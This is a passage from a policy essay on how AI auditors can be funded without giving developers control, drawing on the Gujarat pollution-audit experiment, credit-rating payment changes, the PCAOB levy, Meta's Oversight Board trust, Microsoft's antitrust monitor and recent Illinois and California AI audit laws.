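- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of these control plants without warning the auditors.

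At the control plants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The false readings tended to sit just under the limit, where they attracted little attention. The readings for particulates, the fine dust and soot in boiler smoke, show this clearly:

| Share of particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | Control plants | Plants under the new system |
|---|---|---|
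| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors put only 7% of the control plants over the particulate limit, while the re-checks put 59% over it.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80% across all pollutants, though some continued, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows. Fifteen of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, which let the researchers compare each firm's reports under the two. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms signing up for it.

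Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the control plants. Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the overall difference came from a few extremely dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

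The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, and they mostly stayed above the limit. This fits the way the regulator punished plants, since honest reports reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them. A reading more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or a cut in utilities more than 70% of the time, while a reading just over the limit did so less than 10% of the time.

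### Several things changed at once

The researchers in Gujarat introduced all the changes as one package, and their sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment can't show that auditors tell the truth when the client stops paying them. In terms of the model, random assignment and the flat fee brought d close to 0, while the re-checks raised q. The better pay probably raised L as well, since an auditor who lost this work would lose more income.

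Some evidence helps separate the effects of the new system's parts. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at the plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control plants. The central pool had already been paying these auditors for a year, so the source of pay can't explain the jump. This comparison relies on timing, not random assignment, so it's weaker evidence than the main result. Tentative evidence also suggests that re-checks work even when the client pays. At the control plants, audit firms reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a re-check.

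The parts of the reform may also depend on each other. If a central pool pays but plants still choose their auditors, the plants can shop for a lenient one. If a regulator assigns auditors but the fee is too low, the auditors can't afford to take the readings. Without re-checks, a plant can bribe its auditor with little risk. A central fund for AI audits, with no other changes, would copy only one part of the reform, and there's no evidence that this part works alone.

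The package seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also note that two years is a short time and that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

A change in who pays credit rating agencies comes closer to isolating the effect of the payer. These agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. A company wants a high rating so it can borrow at a lower interest rate.

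For four years, issuers paid Moody's for bond ratings while investors still paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid S&P. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. A change in the economy probably doesn't explain this, because it would presumably have affected both agencies' ratings.

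In a summary of their study, Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about a fifth of a rating category. That lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, meaning those that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. This is the most convincing part of the study, because a general change in S&P's methods should have raised other ratings too.

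A higher rating isn't necessarily wrong, since S&P may have been too harsh when investors paid. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) provides more direct evidence on accuracy. Companies that had been with a rating agency longer got better ratings than otherwise similar companies, but they didn't default less often. The benefit was larger for companies with more reason to pressure the agency or to game the information they gave it. A client that has learned how its auditor works can get a better report without the auditor hiding anything.

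Clients can also take their business elsewhere. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that couldn't get a top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency would go to another.

The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that the issuer-pays model gives investors a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives do, despite the conflict of interest. The think tank points out that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in the crisis. But this shows only that the agencies put the securities in roughly the right order, which they could have done even if every rating was too high.

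Some evidence also suggests that investors who pay get the ratings they want. Fazeli (2020) found in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold extra capital against low-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them buy a high-yield bond without holding the extra capital. Changing who pays removes the issuer's influence but doesn't guarantee an accurate rating.

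Owners may matter as well. Two shareholders, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to companies in which these two had important investments. The difference grew with the size and age of the investment. A rule that dealt only with fees would not cover ownership.

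### Why financial audits look better

Studies of financial auditors are more reassuring. An auditor who doubts that a company can stay in business is supposed to add a "going-concern" warning to its report. Companies don't want these warnings because they can scare off lenders. If fees discouraged auditors from reporting problems, auditors who earn more from a client should issue fewer warnings. But *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no significant link between these warnings and the auditor's fees from the client, whether for the audit, for other services such as consulting, or in total.

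*Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies* covers 203 companies that went bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, so a going-concern warning would have been right in every case. It, too, reports no significant relationship between the auditor's fees and whether the auditor issued a warning.

In Australia, by contrast, Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors who earned more from other services gave distressed clients fewer warnings. That could be bias, or the extra work could have taught auditors which clients would survive, as the profession has long argued. Koivula and Tlaie say that research on financial auditing shows a systematic bias in management's favour, but these results are too mixed to support such a strong claim.

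The findings on financial audits don't necessarily contradict those from Gujarat and the bond market. The client pays for a financial audit whether the fee is large or small, so if being paid by the client at all makes auditors a little more lenient, comparing large fees with small ones won't reveal it.

Financial auditors also have more to fear, because investors may sue them and regulators may investigate when a company collapses soon after a clean report. Suppose this raises q × L in the earlier example from $2.5 million to $20 million. Doubling the client's future fees to $40 million would then raise d × F only to $12 million, and the auditor would still report the fault. Auditors in Gujarat could in principle face serious penalties, but their work was rarely checked.

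The Gujarat researchers could also compare the auditors' readings with their own, whereas a going-concern warning is a yes-or-no judgement at the end of an audit. An auditor who wanted to please a client could look less carefully, find nothing and sincerely see no need for a warning. Fees aren't random either, since large or complicated companies pay more, and those companies may also differ in how likely they are to fail.

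A finding of no average effect can also hide a few disasters. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and Koivula and Tlaie write that it ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. In AI, one missed fault could do great harm, so the rare case may matter more than the average.

### How far this applies to AI

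None of these studies is about AI auditors. The bond ratings are probably the closest comparison, because a rating agency, like an AI evaluator, makes a judgement partly from information that the client controls. The ratings suggest a modest bias, a fifth of a rating category, concentrated where the client has the most at stake. A similar bias could still matter a great deal for a model close to the line between safe and unsafe to release.

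AI auditors have far fewer potential clients. An audit firm in Gujarat that lost one textile plant as a client could look for work at hundreds of others, while an evaluator that loses one of the few leading developers may lose much of its income. Developers can also choose among evaluators before any audit begins. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) raises the possibility that companies prefer to work with outsiders whose tests are easier. The published results would then look too good even if every evaluator reported honestly, because evaluators with the hardest tests wouldn't get the work.

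A bigger difference is that auditors of AI developers depend on the developers for access. A plant in Gujarat couldn't dismiss its assigned auditor, and the regulator could close the plant for not submitting an audit, though about 30% of the plants in the sample still didn't submit one in the first year. AI developers have mostly taken part in audits voluntarily.

Having someone else pay the fee doesn't bring d down to 0, because even an unpaid evaluator can fear losing access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) also describes this pressure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that future access to a developer's models is worth $10 million to an evaluator, and that a harsh report adds 30 percentage points to the chance of losing it. An honest report then costs the evaluator $3 million on average, which is still more than the $2.5 million cost of hiding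 the fault.

Errors are also much harder to detect in AI audits. The re-checkers in Gujarat could go back to the same chimney with the same instruments. In AI, Kalkar and colleagues write, many methods still need validation, so if a second team gets a different answer, the test may be unreliable rather than the first auditor. A second team may not get access at all. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have not included access to developers' live internal systems. These problems keep q low, and they are the main reason not to be too reassured by the studies of financial auditors, whose mistakes can come to light when a client goes bankrupt.

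Re-checks should still work for some kinds of AI audit. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 98% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, a second team with access to the same version can run the requests again. If an auditor reports that a developer tested a model before its staff used it, someone else can inspect the same logs. A judgement that a model has no hidden tendency to deceive its developer would be much harder to re-check, because two honest teams could study the same evidence and disagree.

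## How can money reach an auditor without giving the payer control?

The central pool that paid auditors in Gujarat had to fund only a two-year experiment. Permanent oversight of AI needs money every year, and many of the parties rich enough to supply it have a stake in the audit results.

Outside AI, governments and companies have used a compulsory levy, an irrevocable trust, and monitors that a company pays but an authority appoints. A pooled fund for AI audits, to which developers would contribute, is still a proposal. These mechanisms differ in who holds the money, who appoints the auditor, and who can stop the auditor's funding.

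### A compulsory levy

In the US, companies that sell shares to the public must hire an accounting firm to audit their accounts. From 1977 to 2002, a small body called the Public Oversight Board oversaw how these firms regulated themselves. The accountants' trade association, the AICPA, had set up this system as an alternative to new laws. The firms paid for the board through the AICPA's SEC Practice Section, named after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets.

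In December 1999, the SEC's chief accountant asked the board to check whether the firms were obeying the rules on independence from their clients. The board proposed a plan for reviewing the eight largest, all of which were members of the practice section. Brumbeloe (2000), the section's director, replied on 3 May that the section would not pay any invoice that included charges for these reviews until all parties had agreed on whether to hold them and on a work plan.

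James Schiro, the chief executive of PricewaterhouseCoopers, objected, saying that funding for the reviews "must be continued" and that his firm would pay its share, according to Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008). But in September, the SEC (2000) wrote to the board that several firms and the AICPA had cut off the funding, and set out a substitute for the reviews that SEC staff had negotiated. The board would assess the firms' systems for staying independent, and either the board or other accounting firms would test those systems. The board would publish two reports, neither of which would disclose violations. The SEC also asked the board to say promptly if the section or any firm objected to paying for this version too.

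Charles Bowsher, chairman of the Public Oversight Board, told the Senate in 2002 that the accounting firms controlled the board's funding and had used that control to restrict its work. The trade association had also insisted on a ceiling for the board's funds. The *POB Annual Report* (2002) puts the initial ceiling at $5.2 million. By the time he testified, the board had voted to shut itself down, after the SEC and the firms worked out a replacement in private talks. In March 2002, the board was still asking the SEC to find an independent person to do the reviews it had been unable to complete.

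The firms changed the scope of an inquiry into themselves by refusing to pay the bill. A payer that approves invoices one at a time can control an auditor in the same way, without a seat on the auditor's board or a right to edit its reports.

#### How the levy works

After Enron's collapse, Congress replaced the voluntary system with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which it created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets standards for their work, inspects it and can discipline them. It gets most of its money from a levy called the accounting support fee, in four steps:

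1. The PCAOB drafts a budget. The SEC comments on the draft and then approves or rejects the final version.
2. The PCAOB subtracts the smaller registration and annual fees that it collects. The remainder is the support fee.
3. It divides the fee among public companies and stockbrokers. According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, an ordinary company generally has to pay only if its average market value is above $75 million.
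4. It sends out the bills, and the U.S. Code obliges companies to pay them.

The U.S. Code (2021) gives the formula for a company's share:

company's fee = total fee on companies × (company's average market value ÷ average market value of all the companies that pay)

Companies owe $280.3 million in total for 2026. Ignoring some adjustments between types of company, a company with 0.1% of the total market value pays about $280,000. It pays the same amount whether the PCAOB praises or criticises its accounting firm, and the accounting firm can't block the payment.

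The levy pays only for the PCAOB. Public companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. In the model from the previous section, such a body would raise q, the chance of getting caught, and L, the loss from getting caught. It would do little about d, the risk of losing the client, because developers would still hire their own auditors. To lower d as well, a levy would have to pay for the audits themselves, and someone other than the developer would have to choose the auditor.

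#### The PCAOB in 2026

The SEC now holds much of the power that the accounting firms once had. It appoints the PCAOB's members, and the PCAOB's standards and budget need its approval, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Unveils Draft Strategic Plan for 2026-2030, Seeks Public Feedback*.

In January, the SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The support fee fell by 18.4% to $306 million, and the chairperson's pay fell by 52%. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, said the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and called the budget a significant part of the SEC's oversight. The White House budget office also applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, although its money comes from companies. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) lists the amount held back for 2026 as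 $20.6 million. The PCAOB gets back the $22.8 million it had to set aside in 2025, so the cuts delay its money more than they reduce it.

Eight days after approving the budget, the SEC (2026) appointed a new PCAOB chairman and three other new board members. The chairman, Jim Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst and Young, one of the largest firms that the PCAOB inspects. In August, the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). On 2 November, the SEC approved changes to a rule on audit firms' quality control. Vien (*PCAOB approves modernized inspections*) calls this rule the foundation of Logothetis's plan to examine fewer audit files and focus more on quality control systems.

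When the firms withheld money in 2000, they got a similar shift from looking for violations to looking at systems. This time the change came from the overseer's chairman, with the SEC's approval. Nothing here shows that the firms asked for it, and it may be good policy, since a weak system can spoil hundreds of audits. But a levy clearly doesn't protect an auditor from the government that approves its budget.

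Congress can also abolish the levy. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, by 215 to 214, that would have ended the levy and moved the PCAOB's work into the SEC (Ho, 2025, *Former Regulators, Academics Say Provision to Eliminate PCAOB Violates Byrd Rule*). The plan stalled in June, when the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it would need 60 votes. Flook (2025) wrote in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate* that the bill would almost certainly not get them.

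In 2002, Bowsher proposed a design that would have given the SEC less power over appointments. The heads of the SEC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury would together have appointed a seven-member board, and only a two-thirds vote of the board could have removed a member. A new SEC chairman would have needed allies to change the board's direction. Similar rules could protect an auditor funded by an AI levy, though the auditor would still depend on Congress not to repeal the law.

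### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this contribution would be $10 million to $50 million for a top company. Philanthropists could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, which should also ease competition-law concerns about rivals pooling their money.

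As an invented example, suppose Larkfield, the company from the first section, joins a fund with four rivals. Each company's audit costs $12 million.

| Developer | Capital spending on AI | Contribution (0.05%) | Cost of its audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown | $80 billion | $40 million | $12 million |
| Brackley | $60 billion | $30 million | $12 million |
| Corran | $30 billion | $15 million | $12 million |
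| Larkfield | $20 billion | $10 million | $12 million |
| Dunmore | $10 billion | $5 million | $12 million |
| Total | $200 billion | $100 million | $60 million |

After paying for the audits, the fund has $40 million left. It spends $15 million on re-checks by a second team and $5 million on administration, and puts $20 million into a reserve. Ashdown pays eight times as much as Dunmore but doesn't get a bigger or gentler audit.

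The fund has a list of eight accredited assessors and assigns them like this:

1. For each developer, it removes any assessor with a conflict of interest, such as a consulting contract with that developer or staff who own its shares.
2. It removes any assessor that has audited the developer for the last three years.
3. It draws one of the remaining names at random.
4. The developer may object only on grounds of security or a conflict that the fund missed, and an arbitrator from outside the industry decides.

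Suppose two assessors sell consulting to Larkfield and another has reached the three-year limit. Each of the other five has a one in five chance of getting the job, so Larkfield can't promise any of them more work in return for a mild report. An assessor could still fear that the fund will drop it from the list, so the fund should remove assessors only for published reasons, such as failing a re-check.

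Capable evaluators are still scarce, so the first two steps might leave only one candidate or none. The fund would then have to relax its conflict-of-interest rules, or pay to train new evaluators before it could rely on a random draw.

The formula also has a loophole, because a developer that rents its chips from a cloud company may have little capital spending of its own, however large its models are. Charging a percentage of all spending on computing power, rented or owned, would fix this, but someone would have to check the figures.

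#### Could the contributors take over the fund?

Keeping contributors off the fund's board would help, but they could still control its work by withholding money, as the accounting firms did in 2000 when they refused to pay for an inquiry. The fund therefore shouldn't need contributors' approval for its work plan, and their payments should be due before it draws the assessors' names.

A large contributor can also gain influence by threatening to leave. Ashdown supplies 40% of the fund's money, so such a threat would worry any director. Without Ashdown, the fund would collect $60 million a year and spend $80 million on audits, re-checks and administration. A $40 million reserve, built up over two years, would cover the $20 million annual shortfall for two more years. The fund could then refuse Ashdown's demands and have time to replace the money.

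The developers could also agree that they want cheap, easy audits. Rivals may want a harsh audit of Larkfield alone, but when all five companies face the same tests, they all gain if the tests are weak. Koivula and Tlaie want industry, academics and nonprofits to help write the rules on who qualifies as an assessor and which methods the fund approves. Developers know a lot about testing and should be able to point out bad tests, but they shouldn't vote on the final list.

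Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That would start the fund quickly but give developers a lot of influence over its constitution. The founders could limit that influence by writing the voting and removal rules before they know which assessors will audit whom.

#### What if some developers refuse to pay?

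In a voluntary fund, Dunmore can save $5 million by staying out and still benefit if the fund increases public trust in AI companies. The developers that stay out may also be the ones that most need an audit.

The simplest answer is a law that makes everyone pay, which would turn the contribution into a levy. Without one, governments and businesses could reward developers for joining. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers charge less for companies that have had a credible assessment, though they admit that AI risks are hard to insure because they could affect many companies and countries at once. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy. A developer that wants a defence contract might then find it worthwhile to pay $5 million.

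A developer could also pay its share and then refuse to let the assessor see anything useful. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors must have enough access, and propose a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate. But a private fund can impose only the sanctions its members have agreed to, and a member can leave.

### An irrevocable trust

The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, about which posts to leave up or take down. Meta funds it through a trust, whose trustees hold the money and may legally spend it only on running the board. Meta can't take back money it has put in. A separate company under the trust employs the staff and contracts with the board's members, as Facebook's *An Update on Building a Global Oversight Board* (2019) explains.

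Meta has topped up the trust several times:

| Year | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $130 million | Six years |
| 2022 | $150 million | Three years |
| 2024 | At least $30 million a year | Three years |
| 2026 | Undisclosed | Through 2028 |

Lawfare gives the six-year period for the first $130 million, and Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) gives the three-year period for the next $150 million. The later rows draw on Tolomia's *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (2026).

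The trust stops Meta from doing what the accounting firms did in 2000. If the Oversight Board starts an embarrassing case, Meta can't withhold the money for it, because that money is already in the trust. But Meta decides whether to put in more. The 2022 commitment averaged $50 million a year, and the minimum in 2024 was $30 million, 40% lower. This doesn't show that Meta was punishing the board, since $30 million was only a minimum and the board may have needed less. Meta also renewed the funding in 2026, after the board had criticised its changes to fact-checking (MediaPost, *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*).

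In the model, the threat of losing future funding is weak just after a top-up and grows as the money runs out. An AI developer could reduce this threat by paying three years ahead, so that a harsh report this year couldn't affect the auditor's budget until the fourth year. It could also create an endowment that pays for audits from its investment income, so that the auditor would never have to ask the developer for money again. This would be expensive. At a return of 4% a year, Larkfield's $12 million audit would need an endowment of $300 million.

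#### The powers Meta kept

Meta also kept several powers that have nothing to do with the size of its payments:

- **Trustees.** Meta selected the individual trustees, and the 2020 version of the trust agreement let it appoint their successors. If it failed to do so within 90 days, the corporate trustee could choose one, or a trustee could ask a court to, according to Facebook's *Oversight Board Third Deed of Amendment* (2020).
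- **Changes to the rules.** Under the agreement that Facebook (2020) published, the trustees needed Meta's consent to amend it. The current version, from the Oversight Board (2026), still has a section on actions that require Meta's consent.
- **The first members.** Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then joined it in selecting the other members. A committee of the board selects later candidates, according to the charter of the Oversight Board (2023).
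- **Scope.** Meta can decide not to ask for advice. In May 2022, Axios reports, it withdrew a request for guidance on posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, which the board called "disappointing".
- **Policy.** The board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta, but its wider recommendations don't.

Most of Meta's influence over the board's membership came at the beginning, and that influence should fade as the board replaces its own members. Meta's power over the trustees could last longer. An AI developer that wanted to give up more control could let a court or a university appoint the trustees from the start and require an outsider's consent for any change to the trust.

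In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, Carozza, the board's co-chair, says it plans to share lessons with AI developers. His position gives him an interest in promoting the model. The board reviews disputed Facebook posts that anyone can look at, while an AI auditor may need to search private training data for a fault that nobody has noticed. A trust can fund that search, but the developer still controls access to the data.

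### A monitor that the company pays and an authority appoints

In 2002, a US court ended the government's antitrust (competition law) case against Microsoft with a judgment that restricted how the company could treat its rivals. The judgment created a technical committee of three software experts to help enforce it. The federal and state governments that brought the case picked one member, Microsoft picked another, and those two picked the third. The court then appointed all three.

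Microsoft paid all of the committee's costs, including an office on Microsoft's campus, on terms that the governments approved. It could dispute a bill only by going to court and proving that the amount was unreasonable. Even if it won, it normally had to pay the committee's legal costs as well as its own. The accounting firms in 2000 could stop an inquiry by doing nothing, whereas Microsoft would have had to start a lawsuit.

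The committee could interview Microsoft's staff, inspect its documents and see its source code. It reported to the governments every six months, and immediately if it suspected a violation. Microsoft paid the committee, but a court order guaranteed both the pay and the access, so the committee depended on Microsoft less than METR, which is unpaid, depends on OpenAI.

However, Microsoft's choice of one member gave it some say over the third. Committee members could not make public statements about their work, so outsiders had to rely on what the governments chose to tell them. The committee could not give Microsoft orders, and the governments could not use its findings as evidence in court, so they would have had to prove any violation again.

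The European Commission uses similar monitors for mergers. It often approves a merger on condition that the companies sell part of their business, and a monitoring trustee checks that they do. The merging companies propose the trustee and pay it. The Commission must approve the choice, can give the trustee instructions, and can have it replaced. It won't accept the companies' own auditors as trustees. If the companies miss the deadline for the sale, a divestiture trustee can sell the business for them, with no minimum price, and the companies can't direct this trustee even though they pay it.

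Merging companies still draw up the list of candidates, so a firm that wants to be a trustee again has some reason to protect its reputation with these companies and their lawyers. The Commission could remove this incentive by drawing up the list itself.

An authority also needs the legal power to set up such an arrangement. In a separate competition case in 2007, an EU court struck down the Commission's demand that Microsoft pay for a monitoring trustee, because the Commission had no power to impose those costs or to give a trustee such wide access. Merging companies accept a trustee because they want permission to merge. A government could similarly ask an AI developer to accept a monitor in return for a licence or a settlement, but if the developer needs nothing from the government, only a law can make it accept one.

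### Safeguards against a captured auditor

Brundage and colleagues recommend protections that would help however auditors are paid. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers, and people would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. The waiting period makes it harder for a developer to reward a friendly auditor with a job, but it also reduces the already small number of available experts.

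They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for an auditor that accepts weaker ones. If every auditor had to insist on the same right to publish, for example, OpenAI would gain nothing by choosing the auditor that asked for least. Auditors could change the scope of an audit when new problems came up and choose their own measures of success. Developers could correct factual errors but not put undue pressure on the conclusions.

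Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. They expect private auditors to do most of the auditing, partly because governments would need enough expertise to do it all themselves and would have to keep up with a fast-moving industry.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to be more involved where a few companies dominated the industry, its failures could hurt outsiders, its risks were uncertain, its claims were costly to verify, and the information was sensitive. In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public bodies judge the results and help collect the evidence.

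Stein and colleagues also distinguish private auditors that a public body appoints from those that the audited company selects. Drawing on earlier research, they expect auditors to be lenient if they want the company to choose them again, and to do good work if they want a public body to do so. But they note that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting.

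For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could handle security and governance audits, as well as tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. A large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this.

The comparison shows how governments have divided up the work, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure which regimes work best. With only nine cases, it also can't separate the effect of concentration from the effect of risk. Their recommendation still makes sense for the most sensitive tests, because a public body with legal powers doesn't have to bargain with the developer for access. But its budget could be cut, as the PCAOB's was this year.

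### Who holds each lever

The table applies the seven levers from the first section to the four mechanisms. In the PCAOB's case, the audited party is an accounting firm.

| Lever | Levy (PCAOB) | Pooled fund (proposed) | Trust (Oversight Board) | Company-paid monitor (Microsoft's committee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The SEC appoints the board | The fund | Meta chose the first co-chairs; a board committee now selects members | The governments and Microsoft pick one member each, and those two pick the third |
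| Scope | The PCAOB, under standards that the SEC approves | The fund and its assessors | The board, though Meta decides when to ask for policy advice | The court, through its judgment |
| Access | The law compels the accounting firms | The developer, unless a law compels it | Meta | The judgment compels Microsoft |
| Staffing | The PCAOB | The assessor | The trust's separate company | The committee, with the governments' approval |
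| Renewal of funds | The SEC each year; Congress can end the levy | The developers, unless a law makes them pay | Meta | The court, for as long as the judgment lasts |
| Publication | The PCAOB, within legal limits | Depends on the fund's contracts | The board, except for confidential information | The governments; the committee can't speak publicly |
| Orders to the party under audit | The PCAOB can discipline accounting firms | The developer keeps this power | The board on individual posts, Meta on policy | The court |

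## What do current laws and proposals require?

A law could guarantee an auditor the access that OpenAI's assessors had to bargain for. It could also let someone other than the developer choose the auditor, or collect the fee and pass it on. US states have started to legislate on access, but they still let developers choose and pay their auditors. The EU has gone further, but only for investigations its officials decide to open.

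These texts can be compared by who chooses the auditor, who pays, who controls the work, and who may order the developer to act.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit by an auditor the developer hires

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Annual audits begin in 2028, which gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

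The developer hires the auditor and may pay it, and the state doesn't have to approve the choice. The auditor needs relevant expertise. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the results.

These rules don't address the worry about renewal. Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier sections, could pay a flat $12 million in 2028, dislike the report, and hire a more lenient firm in 2029. The act has no minimum contract length and no rule about dismissing auditors. It also doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would surely count, but a court might have to decide whether a consulting firm that also sells the developer's products has such an interest.

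The act gives auditors much stronger access rights than a voluntary agreement does. The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the act. The developer can still limit how the auditor handles the material, by requiring the auditor to read it on the developer's premises and by restricting note-taking and copying.

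The act does less to help auditors interview staff. It protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor as a recipient. An engineer who thinks her team skipped a safety check therefore has clear protection if she tells the attorney general, but not if she tells the auditor.

#### What the Illinois auditor checks

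The auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of the act's main section, which include writing, publishing and following a safety framework. In this framework, the developer sets its own thresholds for when it considers a model dangerous. The act doesn't require the auditor to test any models or judge whether the thresholds are sensible. If Larkfield set its threshold for hacking ability far too high and followed its own rules, an auditor could truthfully report that it had complied.

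The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. Even the state is entitled only to the redacted copy. Unlike Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, the act gives the auditor no right to tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

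A bad audit gives nobody the power to stop a release. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. That is a weak threat to Larkfield, which would have to spend $12 million on the audit, more than the fine for a single missed one. Larkfield might commission the audit anyway to protect its reputation, and a court might count several violations if it didn't.

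Illinois also charges each developer a share of the state agency's estimated cost of administering the act that year, plus any earlier deficit. This money funds the agency, but the developer still pays the auditor directly.

### New York: a fee without an audit

New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to pay assessments towards the cost of running the scheme, but it doesn't require an independent audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). It therefore doesn't specify who should pay an auditor.

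California's frontier AI law of 2025 has no audit requirement either. An earlier version would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and give it any materials it reasonably needed, with the results going to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The committee lists several other California bills that lost their audit clauses or failed. It thinks the main obstacle was that nobody had settled who could conduct an audit or to what standard.

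### California: rules for auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws that address this obstacle. They regulate the auditors without requiring developers to hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public register. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law unless they have registered. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text, which includes these rules on independence:

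- An auditor can't take a job if it has a financial, business or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It can't audit its own work, such as a monitoring system that it helped the developer to build.
- It can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the developer's employee in the past 12 months.
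- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the developer while working on the audit.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them apply for one as soon as they finish their report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the law's.

The auditor gives its report to the developer and must describe in it any material gaps in its access. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register, which would end its business in compliance audits. In the model from the third section, the threat of removal raises L, the loss to an auditor caught hiding a fault.

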